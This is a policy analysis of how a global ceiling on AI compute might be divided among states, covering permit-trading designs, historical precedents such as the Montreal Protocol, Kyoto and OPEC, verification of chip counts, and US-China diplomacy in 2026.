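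A world body could also skip the national step and sell permits to companies itself. States would then have to divide the revenue instead of the chips. If they divided it by population, companies in the United States would pay about $62 billion and the American government would get back roughly $3.4 billion. If they divided it by present holdings, the American government would get back everything those companies had paid. States would therefore have much the same dispute over shares, but about money.

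### Risk-weighted permits for training

Two published proposals describe in more detail how compute permits might work. One, Christoph's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (World Economic Forum, February 2026), would limit only the most consequential training runs. A regulator would define these runs by the compute they use and by signs of what the model can do, and would cap their total compute in a given period. Developers would need permits, which they could trade. Random audits and rising penalties would make cheating cost more than compliance.

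The number of permits a run requires would depend on its risk as well as its size:

permits needed = compute × risk multiplier

Independent evaluators would help set the multiplier, and developers with better safeguards would get a lower one. Banking rules similarly require banks to hold more capital against riskier loans.

Suppose a regulator issues 100 permits, each for 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and two developers each plan a run of 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. A developer with a multiplier of 0.8 needs 32 permits, and one with a multiplier of 1.5 needs 60. At $10 million a permit, the less careful developer pays $280 million more. It would save money by adopting safeguards that earned it the lower multiplier, as long as they cost less than that.

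The multiplier also changes how much compute the ceiling allows. If every developer had a multiplier of 0.8, the 100 permits would cover 1.25 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. At 1.5, they would cover about 6.7 × 10<sup>26</sup>. This may suit a single regulator, who wants to be stricter about each operation when developers are careless. But if each state had its own share of permits and its own evaluators, a government could double its companies' compute by giving them all a multiplier of 0.5 instead of 1. Christoph suggests that coalitions recognise one another's audits, which would make this problem worse unless the states also agreed on how to evaluate developers. A treaty could prevent it by limiting each state's actual compute as well as its weighted total.

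Christoph would use auction revenue to pay for audits, evaluation facilities and safety work in countries that lack them. That would give poorer countries more say in how others use AI, though not more chips. He does not set national shares. He acknowledges that developers might split a run to stay below the threshold, that governments might misuse the monitoring, and that compute, unlike carbon dioxide emissions, is not itself a harm.

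### Allowances for running models

Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, would limit the running of models and exempt training, the reverse of Christoph's plan. They want to save energy and help small companies and academics compete, and they fear that a limit on training would damage research. A governing body would give each large company a yearly allowance:

allowance = output × benchmark × assistance factor

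Output is the number of operations the company performs for its customers, perhaps averaged over two years. The benchmark is the power a reasonably efficient company needs per operation. The assistance factor is normally 1, but the governing body could raise it to reward clean energy or lower it to punish violations or monopolistic behaviour. A company that needs 20% less power per operation than the benchmark could perform 25% more operations than its recorded output, or sell the allowances it didn't need. A company that needs 25% more power than the benchmark would have to buy allowances or perform fewer operations.

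Bornstein and Bedi would give allowances out for free because they worry that companies would otherwise move to countries without the system. This is less of a concern under a world ceiling. A company that moved from France to Malaysia would need part of Malaysia's share, so its move would not raise the world total.

Their mathematical result concerns how much compute a company chooses to use. They assume that more compute, x, improves a company's models at a diminishing rate, that each operation costs a fixed amount a, and that companies can buy or sell allowances at a fixed price b. The company then chooses the amount that maximises

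−x<sup>−k</sup> − ax + b × (allowances sold),

where k describes how quickly extra compute improves performance. Without permits, the best choice is

x = (k ÷ a)<sup>1/(k+1)</sup>

and with them it is

x = (k ÷ (a + b))<sup>1/(k+1)</sup>.

The second amount is smaller because b is positive. If k is 1 and both a and b are 0.01, use falls from 10 units to about 7.1. The company's allowance does not appear in the formula, so a company with an allowance of 10 uses 7.1 and sells the rest, while one with no allowance buys 7.1.

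The proof depends heavily on the fixed price. If every company were identical and had an allowance of 10, all of them would want to sell at that price and none would want to buy. In a real market the price would therefore fall to zero, and each company would go back to using 10. Bornstein and Bedi show that charging for compute reduces its use, as a tax would, but not that their allowances would produce such a charge. The model also covers a single year and leaves out saving allowances for later. Over several years, a company that used more compute would record a higher output and so receive a larger allowance, which would encourage the use that the system is meant to reduce.

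For the same reason, the formula does not cap total allowances. If every company doubled its output while the benchmark stayed the same, total allowances would double. A treaty could scale all allowances down to fit a fixed total, but companies in fast-growing countries would then take allowances from companies elsewhere unless each state had its own total. Bornstein and Bedi do not propose any such totals. They expect small, efficient companies to earn money by selling surplus allowances, but large companies may be more efficient. Bornstein and Bedi themselves report that Google has cut emissions per prompt more than 30-fold, and that companies in poor countries often have older chips that need more power for the same work.

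### When trade makes the first division irrelevant

David Montgomery proved in 1972 that in a competitive market for pollution licences, trade leads to the cheapest way of meeting the limit, however the regulator first distributes the licences. A company's initial allowance therefore affects how much money it makes from the licences, but not how many it ends up using. *The w-value* (2025) has a similar result for a modelled permit market, in which total welfare does not depend on the first allocation but each party's own welfare rises with the permits it starts with.

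An invented market with 100 compute permits shows how this works. American companies would pay $100,000 for their first permit and $1,000 less for each one after that. Indian companies would pay $60,000 for their first, also falling by $1,000 each time. Companies trade until one more permit is worth the same in both countries. This happens at a price of $30,000, when American companies have 70 permits and Indian companies have 30. If India starts with all 100, its companies sell 70 and earn $2.1 million. If the United States starts with all 100, Indian companies buy 30 and pay $900,000.

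The economist Robert Hahn showed in 1984 that a company large enough to influence the permit price trades less than it otherwise would. A large buyer buys fewer permits because each extra purchase raises the price of all the others, and a large seller holds permits back to keep the price up. The final use of permits therefore depends on how they were first distributed, and the result is efficient only if the large company starts with exactly as many permits as it will use. The table's last two rows assume that a single company does all the American trading and that Indian companies are too small to affect the price.

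| Market | Who starts with the permits | Used in the US | Used in India | Price | India earns or pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | India | 70 | 30 | $30,000 | Earns $2.1 million |
| Competitive | United States | 70 | 30 | $30,000 | Pays $900,000 |
| One powerful US company | India | 47 | 53 | $6,700 | Earns $311,000 |
| One powerful US company | United States | 80 | 20 | $40,000 | Pays $800,000 |

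India still gets more compute when the American company is powerful and India starts with the permits, but it earns less than a sixth as much from selling permits. A poor country that agreed to a treaty expecting to sell its share at the competitive price could be badly disappointed.

The real market would fall between these cases. Five American companies own 71% of the world's AI compute, so a few buyers would account for most of the demand, but they compete fiercely with one another. They would have more power over the price if their government bargained on their behalf. A large company might also buy permits it didn't need to keep them from a rival. A treaty could make this harder by requiring anonymous auctions, limiting the number of permits each company may hold, and making permits expire each year.

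### Whether states should be allowed to sell their shares

If Montgomery's conditions held, trade would largely undo any attempt to spread compute around the world. Even if India negotiated a large share, the chips would end up with the companies that could pay most. Some people consider this a decisive objection, because they wanted India to have AI systems for its own hospitals and a place in the industry rather than a payment.

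India might prefer the payment, and without trade much of its share could go unused. In the earlier example with a ceiling of 60 units, equal shares per person would give India 10.8 units when it has chips for only 2. If no state could sell or lend its share, the world would at first use only 26 of the 60 units. The United States would have to switch off almost all of its chips while most other countries waited to buy theirs. Trade would let the world use all 60. Governments that want the ceiling for safety might welcome the 34 unused units, though they could achieve this more openly with a lower ceiling.

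The objection is harder to answer when the rival is another state. A treaty that held China to a tenth of American compute would do little to limit it if China could buy the unused shares of a hundred other countries. The sellers would have no reason to consider how their sales affected the balance between the two powers. The market price would not include that effect either, because companies bid based on the profits they expect.

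Limits on trade could deal with much of this. A treaty could set a maximum for each state, including any permits it bought, or it could let states lease permits for a year but never sell them. A government that leased out its share could then take it back once it had its own data centres. The treaty could also require states to keep part of what they received. The Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty of 1997, had such a rule to stop states from selling permits they would need themselves. Each state had to keep 90% of its allowance, or five times its latest yearly emissions if that was less.

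These limits can help or harm the sellers, depending on who applies them. In the invented market, India earns $2.1 million from unrestricted competitive trade. If its government auctioned only 50 permits to American companies, they would bid the price up to $50,000 per permit and India would earn $2.5 million. But if the treaty allowed Americans to buy only 50 permits and many Indian companies competed to sell to them, the price would fall to $10,000 and India would earn $500,000. Poorer countries would therefore do better to control their own sales than to accept a limit on what rich countries may buy.

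### The Montreal Protocol

Governments have already divided a world limit on goods that private companies make. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, and halons, used in fire extinguishers, because these chemicals destroy the ozone layer. A few companies, such as DuPont in the United States, made most of the world's supply, and many countries only imported it.

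The negotiators put separate limits on what each country made and what it used. They defined a country's consumption as

consumption = production + imports − exports,

with each chemical weighted by how much ozone it destroys, much as analysts weight chips by performance. A country that produced a great deal for export could have a high production limit and a low consumption limit. From 1993, exports to countries outside the treaty no longer reduced the exporter's consumption, so those sales used up the exporter's own limit.

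Double limits would also settle who gets AI chips, which production quotas alone do not. For example, Taiwan could have the right to make 9 million H100-equivalents a year and keep 100,000 of them, while Kenya could have no production quota but the right to import 50,000. Under the CFC limits, CFCs inside a refrigerator counted in the country that put them there, not in the country that imported the refrigerator. The same rule would count chips in the country where they were built into servers, so a chip treaty would instead have to count them where the servers were installed.

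Industrial countries used 1986 as their baseline, a year that had already ended when they signed. They had to freeze CFC consumption at the 1986 level from mid-1989 and cut it by half by 1998. An exception designed for the Soviet Union, which was in the middle of a five-year plan, let it add the output of certain unfinished factories to its baseline if it completed them by the end of 1990.

Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year could delay each step by ten years. Americans were then using more than a kilogram each. Producers in industrial countries could also exceed their own limits by 10% to 15% of the baseline to supply developing countries, so that those countries would not have to build factories that would soon close.

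At first only countries with small industries could freely transfer production rights to other countries, but from 1990 any member could transfer part of its production limit to another, as long as their combined output stayed within their combined limits. A company could then close an inefficient plant in one country and produce more in another. Countries could not trade their CFC consumption limits in the same way, although the members of the European Community could meet theirs jointly. A compute treaty could likewise let chip production move to wherever it is cheapest but bar countries from selling their rights to use chips. That would address the fear that a rival would buy up other countries' shares, but poor countries would lose the income from selling theirs.

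Each government decided how to pass its limits on to companies. The US Environmental Protection Agency gave producers and importers free allowances based on their business in 1986. A company needed both a production allowance and a consumption allowance to make a kilogram of CFCs, but only a consumption allowance to import one. Exporters could get consumption allowances back. Companies could also trade allowances. Under later rules they gave up an extra 1% with each trade, which slightly reduced the total.

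Supply was shrinking, so prices were expected to rise, and the agency thought the producers might gain billions of dollars. Congress responded by taxing the chemicals from 1990, starting at $1.37 a pound for the most common CFCs. The companies kept their free allowances, which had made the system quick to set up, and the government recovered much of the gain. A state that had promised its cloud companies free compute permits could use a tax in the same way.

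China and India stayed out at first because they did not want to pay for a problem that rich countries had mostly caused. In 1990 the members agreed to create a fund, paid for by industrial countries, to cover developing countries' extra costs of switching to other chemicals. The fund had $160 million for its first three years, plus $80 million if China and India joined, which both soon did. Seven industrial and seven developing countries run it, and decisions need a majority in each group. It has since spent billions of dollars on projects such as converting refrigerator factories.

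Members tightened the limits repeatedly as substitutes improved. Industrial countries stopped almost all CFC production and consumption by 1996, and developing countries did so by 2010. Every member of the United Nations has joined the treaty, and the world has phased out about 99% of the chemicals that the treaty's members first agreed to eliminate. A 2022 United Nations scientific assessment projected that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

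This success is encouraging for the mechanisms of a compute treaty, but less so for the fairness of its shares. The CFC limits fell to zero for every country, so a generous baseline helped for only a few years. A lasting ceiling on compute would not fall to zero, so latecomers would eventually need larger shares, not just more time. Chemical companies could also sell substitutes for CFCs, and DuPont expected to profit from them, whereas the only substitute for AI compute is algorithms that need less of it.

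### Surplus permits in Europe and under Kyoto

Carbon markets had more trouble than the Montreal Protocol in setting limits that restricted anyone. When the European Union began its market in 2005, each member government decided how many permits its own companies would get, subject to the European Commission's approval. Governments relied partly on companies' forecasts of their own needs, and none wanted to leave its industry short while its neighbours were generous. For 2005 they issued about 4% more permits than companies needed. When the figures came out in April 2006, the price of a permit fell by about half within weeks. Companies could not save permits for the next period, which began in 2008, so by the end of 2007 the permits were worth almost nothing.

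From 2008, companies could save permits, which kept the price above zero but let surpluses build up. The recession cut industrial output, and by 2013 the surplus was about 2 billion permits, more than a year's worth of emissions. By then the European Union had replaced the national plans with a single cap and made auctions the main method for power companies. It later withheld permits from sale when too many were in circulation. Christoph notes that emissions under the system have since fallen by roughly 47%, though cheaper renewable energy and the recession also contributed.

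Under Kyoto, the surplus of permits came from the 1990 baseline. Russia and Ukraine could emit as much each year from 2008 to 2012 as they had in 1990, just before the Soviet economy collapsed. Their emissions had since fallen far below that level without any climate policy, so they had billions of spare permits. Critics called these "hot air", because a country that bought them could emit more while nobody else emitted less. Some buyers, including Japan, required sellers to spend the money on environmental projects, which at least tied the purchases to later cuts.

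A compute ceiling based on measured holdings would be less likely to start with a surplus, because the world's stock is growing so fast that a 20% surplus would last only about eight weeks. A ceiling based on forecasts is riskier. If negotiators allowed for several more years of such growth and investors then lost confidence in AI, permits could stay nearly worthless for years. States that had accepted money from permit sales instead of chips would then have neither chips nor much money, so they would have good reason to seek a minimum auction price or a guaranteed payment.

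## Whether states would accept their shares and keep to them

A government will accept its share of a global limit on AI compute only if it expects to be better off with the agreement than without it. It will weigh the size of its share, the limits on its rivals, any reduction in the danger from AI, and the growth it would give up.

In the earlier example, the United States holds 75 of the world's 100 units of compute. If Washington valued each unit at $1 billion a year, a proportional cut to 45 units would cost it $30 billion a year. A cut to 2.4 units, an equal share per person, would cost it $72.6 billion a year. Washington would sign only if it valued restraint elsewhere and safer AI more than the compute it gave up. The more a government fears AI, therefore, the smaller the share it would accept, so every government has a reason to hide its fear while it negotiates.

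### Why voluntary agreements tend to stay small

No outside authority can force a state to keep to a treaty. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) modelled what states would agree to without such an authority and found that these treaties achieve little when many countries share the resource. Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues (2026) review three decades of this research in *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation*. The early models predict that only two or three countries will join without extra incentives. They use a test from research on price-fixing cartels, which counts an agreement as stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

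An invented example shows why such agreements stay small. Suppose there are ten identical countries. A country that cuts its compute loses 5, but its cut makes all ten safer by an amount worth 2 to each. A country that cuts alone gains 2 and loses 5, so it won't do it. If three cut together, each gains 6 and loses 5, a net gain of 1. If one of them left, the other two would each gain only 4 and lose 5, so they would stop too. All three would then lose their net gain of 1, so none leaves. A fourth country already gains 6 without cutting. If it joined, it would gain 8 and lose 5, a net gain of only 3, so it stays out. The agreement stops at three members, although each country would have a net gain of 15 if all ten took part.

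Refusing to sell chips to outsiders could change this. If exclusion left an outsider worse off by more than 3, the fourth country would join, and so would the other six. The Montreal Protocol similarly banned trade in ozone-destroying chemicals with non-members. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, notes that members never had to apply the ban because the threat was enough.

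AI compute would also be easier to cover by agreement than emissions. The United States and China together hold about 82% of it, so an agreement between just those two could cover most of the world's chips. They would still need to control exports, because the agreement would soon stop covering most chips if companies could build their next data centres in other countries.

Barrett argues that a treaty has to attract members, make them comply and require large cuts at the same time. Efforts to achieve one of these often weaken another. After the United States refused to join the Kyoto Protocol, Canada and Japan demanded more generous credit for carbon absorbed by their forests before they would ratify it. Negotiators could similarly get every state to sign a compute treaty by setting the ceiling so high that no state had to give anything up.

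### What each state can offer or withhold

**The United States** would give up the most chips under almost any ceiling. It can also offer the most, including chips, access to its AI models and an end to export controls. Without an agreement it could expect to stay ahead, so the most likely reason for it to sign is fear of losing control of AI. Its current policy may make a treaty more attractive to other countries. According to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), President Trump said in November that he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. If he enforces this, countries that hoped to host American data centres would have more reason to want a guaranteed share.

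**China** can refuse to join, and the limit would then not be global. It also controls minerals that chipmakers need. The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* cites American government estimates that China produces 99% of the world's primary gallium and about 80% of its natural graphite. Beijing banned exports of some of these minerals to the United States in December 2024 in response to chip controls, and later suspended the ban. On 24 November 2026 it extended the suspension, despite objecting to new American limits on the chips that Chinese companies can rent abroad.

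It is uncertain how much China wants American chips. Phillips-Robins and Tan reported in April that Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million of Nvidia's H200s. But in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a shortage of Chinese orders, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He thought China was trying to build its own chip industry. If he is right, an offer of chipmaking machines would tempt China more than an offer of chips.

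**Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan** have little AI compute, but each could disrupt chip production. The notes to the MIRI draft on the website If Anyone Builds It estimate that only two or three plants probably support the process behind most AI chips. If South Korea stopped exporting memory, chip output would fall within months, but if the Netherlands stopped exporting lithography machines, existing plants could keep running for as long as someone maintained their equipment. Japanese companies make most of the light-sensitive chemicals that chip plants use every day.

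The countries that chip production depends on would lose a lot of business under a tight ceiling. Factories would sell more than 39 million H100-equivalents in the next year if the world's stock kept growing 3.3-fold a year, but about 3.4 million if the stock stopped growing and a fifth of the chips wore out each year. These countries' governments would probably demand compensation, and since each could hold up production, their combined demands might exceed what the other members were willing to pay.

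Their threats have limits, because a government that stopped its main export industry would hurt its own economy first, and Taiwan depends on American military support. Some of these governments are also aligning their policies more closely with Washington's. The American broadcaster VOA reports that Japan and South Korea were among nine countries that signed a declaration with the United States in November on protecting AI supply chains. VOA's list did not include the Netherlands or Taiwan. A Chinese spokesperson objected to closed, exclusive AI groups.

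**States with little compute** have the least leverage. They could host data centres outside the agreement, but only if someone sold them chips. If members refused, most of these states would have to join on whatever terms they could get. Barrett warns that trade penalties backing an unfair treaty would lack legitimacy and might start a trade war. Offering states access to AI resources in return for joining would be safer, and *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes that leading states might agree to this because they want larger markets.

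Competition between the great powers gives poorer states some bargaining power. Hsiao reports that President Xi Jinping used a September summit in New Delhi to offer developing economies a Chinese-led network for open-source AI. In The Indian Express, a defence and technology adviser urges India to support international oversight only if it gets fair access to compute and models. Neither side can win much support with an offer the other can match, so these states would do best to negotiate with both before committing.

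### Counting the chips

States would be more willing to accept limits if they could check that others kept to theirs. Inspectors could count chips at several points and would learn something different at each.

| Method | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking production | How many chips each plant makes | Chips made before tracking began |
| Registering chips | Who owns each chip and where it should be | Chips that someone has moved or never declared |
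| Inspecting data centres | Whether registered chips are there and running | Undeclared sites |
| Checking cloud companies' records | Who rents the chips | Customers who hide behind intermediaries |

Inspectors could most easily start checking compliance at factories. *If Anyone Builds It* explains that they could recognise today's AI chips by their large high-bandwidth memory and their specialised circuits for multiplying matrices. They could monitor memory production, processor fabrication and the later stages of assembly. If a plant received more memory than its declared chips required, they would have reason to investigate.

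Chips already in use are harder to count, because no international body registered them when they left the factory. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that secret data centres would become much less likely if the major powers began tracking all AI chips now. They could start before agreeing on any shares, which would give them better data for the negotiation.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that inspectors could examine the hardware inside a data centre and question employees. They could also install tamper-detecting meters, which can measure how much power chips use and how they communicate, but not what they calculate, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*. These checks would be enough for a limit on the stock of chips, but a limit on training would require more intrusive ones.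 Even a data centre's location or capacity may reveal military secrets. The Board suggests that rivals could jointly build and guard neutral data centres for sensitive work.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, would add a security processor to each AI chip so that its owner could prove how it had been used. Inspectors would oversee the production of these devices and test a random sample of perhaps one in a thousand. The chance of finding at least one bad device is

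1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>,

where p is the fraction tested and n is the number of bad devices. With 100 bad devices the chance is about 10%, with 1,000 it is 63%, and with 10,000 it is nearly 100%. This suits national shares, because a few hundred hidden chips would hardly affect the balance between large states. The technology itself is unproven. Experts consulted on the feasibility of such hardware range from those who think it could be in mass production within two years, for tens of millions of dollars, to those who think it is impossible.

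Renting and smuggling would complicate any count of a country's compute. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced compute by renting foreign data centres and another 7% through smuggling. On those figures, a register of legal chips located in China would cover only about 60% of the compute that Chinese companies used. Counting compute by user would include the rented share, but inspectors would need records from companies in many countries.

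### When the estimates are wrong

Estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 range from 200,000 Ascend chips to about 800,000, which shows how much a counting error could matter. Phillips-Robins and Tan say the H200, which matches the H100 in processing speed, has about 32% more processing power than Huawei's best chip, the 910C. If all the Ascend chips were 910Cs, the low estimate would equal about 150,000 H100s and the high one about 610,000.

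Suppose the United States has 12.3 million H100-equivalents and China has 1.1 million, not counting Huawei's 2025 output. If a treaty fixed the ratio of US to Chinese compute at 8 to 1, China would be allowed about 1.54 million.

| Huawei's 2025 output | China's total | US-to-China ratio | China's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 chips | 1.25 million | 9.8 to 1 | 290,000 below its limit |
| 800,000 chips | 1.71 million | 7.2 to 1 | 170,000 above its limit |

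China could buy hundreds of thousands more chips under one estimate but would already be breaking the treaty under the other. The estimates differ by about 450,000 H100-equivalents, which is more than the difference between China's limits at 8 to 1 and 10 to 1.

Such errors also have lasting effects. Phillips-Robins and Tan note that if the American government approved a year's exports based on a wrong estimate, the extra chips would remain in use long after it corrected the estimate. They recommend deciding in advance which mistake would do more harm. The United States could do that for its own exports, but China would prefer the opposite mistake. A treaty could avoid some false accusations by treating a state as in violation only when even the lowest credible estimate put it above its limit. This rule would benefit states that hid their production well, so it would work best together with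 factory inspections.

### Why fixed shares drift

Even with perfect counts, fixed shares of compute would not keep countries' AI abilities fixed, because better algorithms get more out of the same chips. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated from models published between 2012 and 2023 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, after t months a fixed stock can do the work of

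original stock × 2<sup>t/8</sup>.

If the compute needed for a given AI ability halves every 8 months, as estimated, then after two years 100 chips could do what 800 did at the start. To hold abilities steady, states would have to cut the ceiling to an eighth of its original level over the same period. The estimate is very uncertain. The halving time could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 14 months, which would mean an efficiency gain of between about 3-fold and 28-fold over two years.

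Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that much of this progress came from methods whose benefits grow with the amount of compute. Small models had improved much less than earlier estimates suggested. If this still holds, a new algorithm would help a state with a large share more than one with a small share, even if both could use it freely. Both studies cover progress only up to 2023, so the present rate could be quite different.

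Better algorithms could also narrow the gap. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes Chinese researchers as highly inventive despite having far less computing power. If China had a tenth of America's compute but used it twice as efficiently, its effective disadvantage would be 5 to 1. Both countries would soon adopt published methods, so lasting differences in efficiency would depend on what companies managed to keep secret.

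Shares also drift because chips differ and wear out. By processing power, 1,000 H200s equal about 1,320 of Huawei's 910Cs. But each H200 has 50% more memory bandwidth, so the Chinese chips would have 12% less bandwidth in total and might serve fewer users. Ageing matters more if one state can't replace the chips that wear out. If the United States kept its stock constant while China lost a fifth of its chips each year and could buy no new ones, a ratio of 10 to 1 would become 12.5 to 1 after a year and nearly 20 to 1 after three.

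These changes make a strong case for regular revision. Aarne and Petrie expect that an international body would have to monitor and renegotiate the thresholds that determine which chips need oversight. Members of the Montreal Protocol adjusted or amended it seven times in its first 11 years, which is somewhat encouraging, though their limits were all falling toward zero.

Reopening the shares every time the ceiling was revised would bring back the whole dispute. States could instead revise the ceiling every year and the shares only every five or ten. They would also have to decide what would happen if they could not agree on a new ceiling. If the old ceiling stayed in force, improving algorithms would gradually weaken it, and states that wanted fewer restrictions could block any change. If the ceiling fell automatically unless members agreed otherwise, states that wanted stricter limits would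 have the advantage.

### OPEC's quotas and the problem of punishment

OPEC has set national oil quotas for decades, and its members can profit by breaking them. In *The Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), the political scientist Jeff Colgan found that members exceeded their quotas 96% of the time between 1982 and 2009, and concluded that OPEC had little or no effect on their production. When other members hold back oil, the price rises, and each member can earn more by selling extra. A binding ceiling on compute would raise the price of computing time and so create the same temptation.

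OPEC's members also had reason to overstate their oil reserves in the 1980s, when larger reserves could support a claim to a larger quota. Several members sharply raised their stated reserves in that decade without announcing matching discoveries, and outsiders could not easily check the figures. Chips are easier to count than underground oil, which is one reason to expect better compliance under a compute treaty.

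Punishing OPEC members that exceeded their quotas was also difficult. Saudi Arabia cut its own output for years to support the price while others overproduced. It then raised output in 1986, and the price roughly halved, which hurt the members that had kept to their quotas as well as those that had cheated. If the United States responded to Chinese cheating by exceeding its own compute share, it might restore the balance of power, but it would destroy the global limit, which was meant for safety.

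The Kyoto Protocol's penalties were hardly better. A country that exceeded its limit by 100 tonnes had to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. Barrett points out that the country could refuse to agree to a limit for that period unless it was generous, or put off the penalty indefinitely. Other members could also bar the country from trading permits, but this would have hurt those that wanted to trade with it.

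Barrett contrasts this with the World Trade Organization, which lets an injured country impose tariffs on the one that broke the rules. In 2003, the European Union threatened tariffs on politically sensitive American goods, including Florida citrus fruit, and the United States dropped its illegal tariffs on steel. The nearest equivalent for compute would be to stop selling chips to the offender. Most countries can't make their own AI chips, whereas an OPEC member can pump its own oil whatever the others do.

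A chip embargo would work slowly. If a fifth of the offender's remaining chips wore out each year, it would still have about half of them after three years, and by then it might have trained the models it wanted. The embargo would also be hard to use against the United States, because Taiwan would have to stop supplying chips to its main protector. Grabisch and colleagues find that making members pay to leave can produce larger stable agreements. States could deposit money with a neutral body and lose it if they left or if inspectors found large undeclared stocks of chips. The deposit would have to be enormous to deter the richest states.

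### What governments have said since September 2026

No major government has publicly proposed national shares of AI compute, and the American government opposes even much weaker forms of international control. Stan (2026) reports in *US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* that Washington planned to press the members of the G20, a group of large economies, not to create new oversight bodies before their December summit in Miami. At the United Nations in September, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected centralised international control of AI.

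The companies are more divided. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI developer Anthropic, called in September for slower AI development. But Hsiao reports that he conceded a verifiable limit between the United States and China might not be achievable. Such a limit would be simpler than a worldwide division in at least one respect, since only two governments would have to agree on it.

Twenty countries and the European Union signed a call for AI to remain under human control, possibly with the help of a global oversight body. The Indian Express lists Germany, South Africa, Canada, Australia, the United Arab Emirates and Singapore among them. The signatories could agree on common rules, but because the United States, China and India did not sign, those rules would cover only a small part of the world's compute.

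The United States and China have begun to talk about AI. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, describes a first official dialogue in September, held while Trump was publicly rejecting AI guardrails. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the two sides agreed to meet again by November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the plans for that meeting were to share methods of testing AI and set up a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents. These measures would build some trust but would not limit either country's chips.

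Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. According to the Chinese news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi called on both countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Trump announced that the two would establish "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

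VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included the understanding on military decisions. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. It also requires little of them, since neither has to give up any chips. Bessent said the understanding would not affect competition between the two countries, and three days before the summit the United States had tightened its limits on China's access to compute.

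Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* reports that British Prime Minister Andy Burnham hopes G20 members will sign a "Manchester compact" on AI in November 2027. His government's outline covers human intervention, reporting of risks and incidents, independent testing and beneficial uses, but does not include a ceiling on compute. According to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, which summarises an analysis by Politico, he will need American and Chinese consent. He will probably begin with private talks in Miami in December, when Britain takes over the G20 presidency and Trump and Xi expect to meet again.
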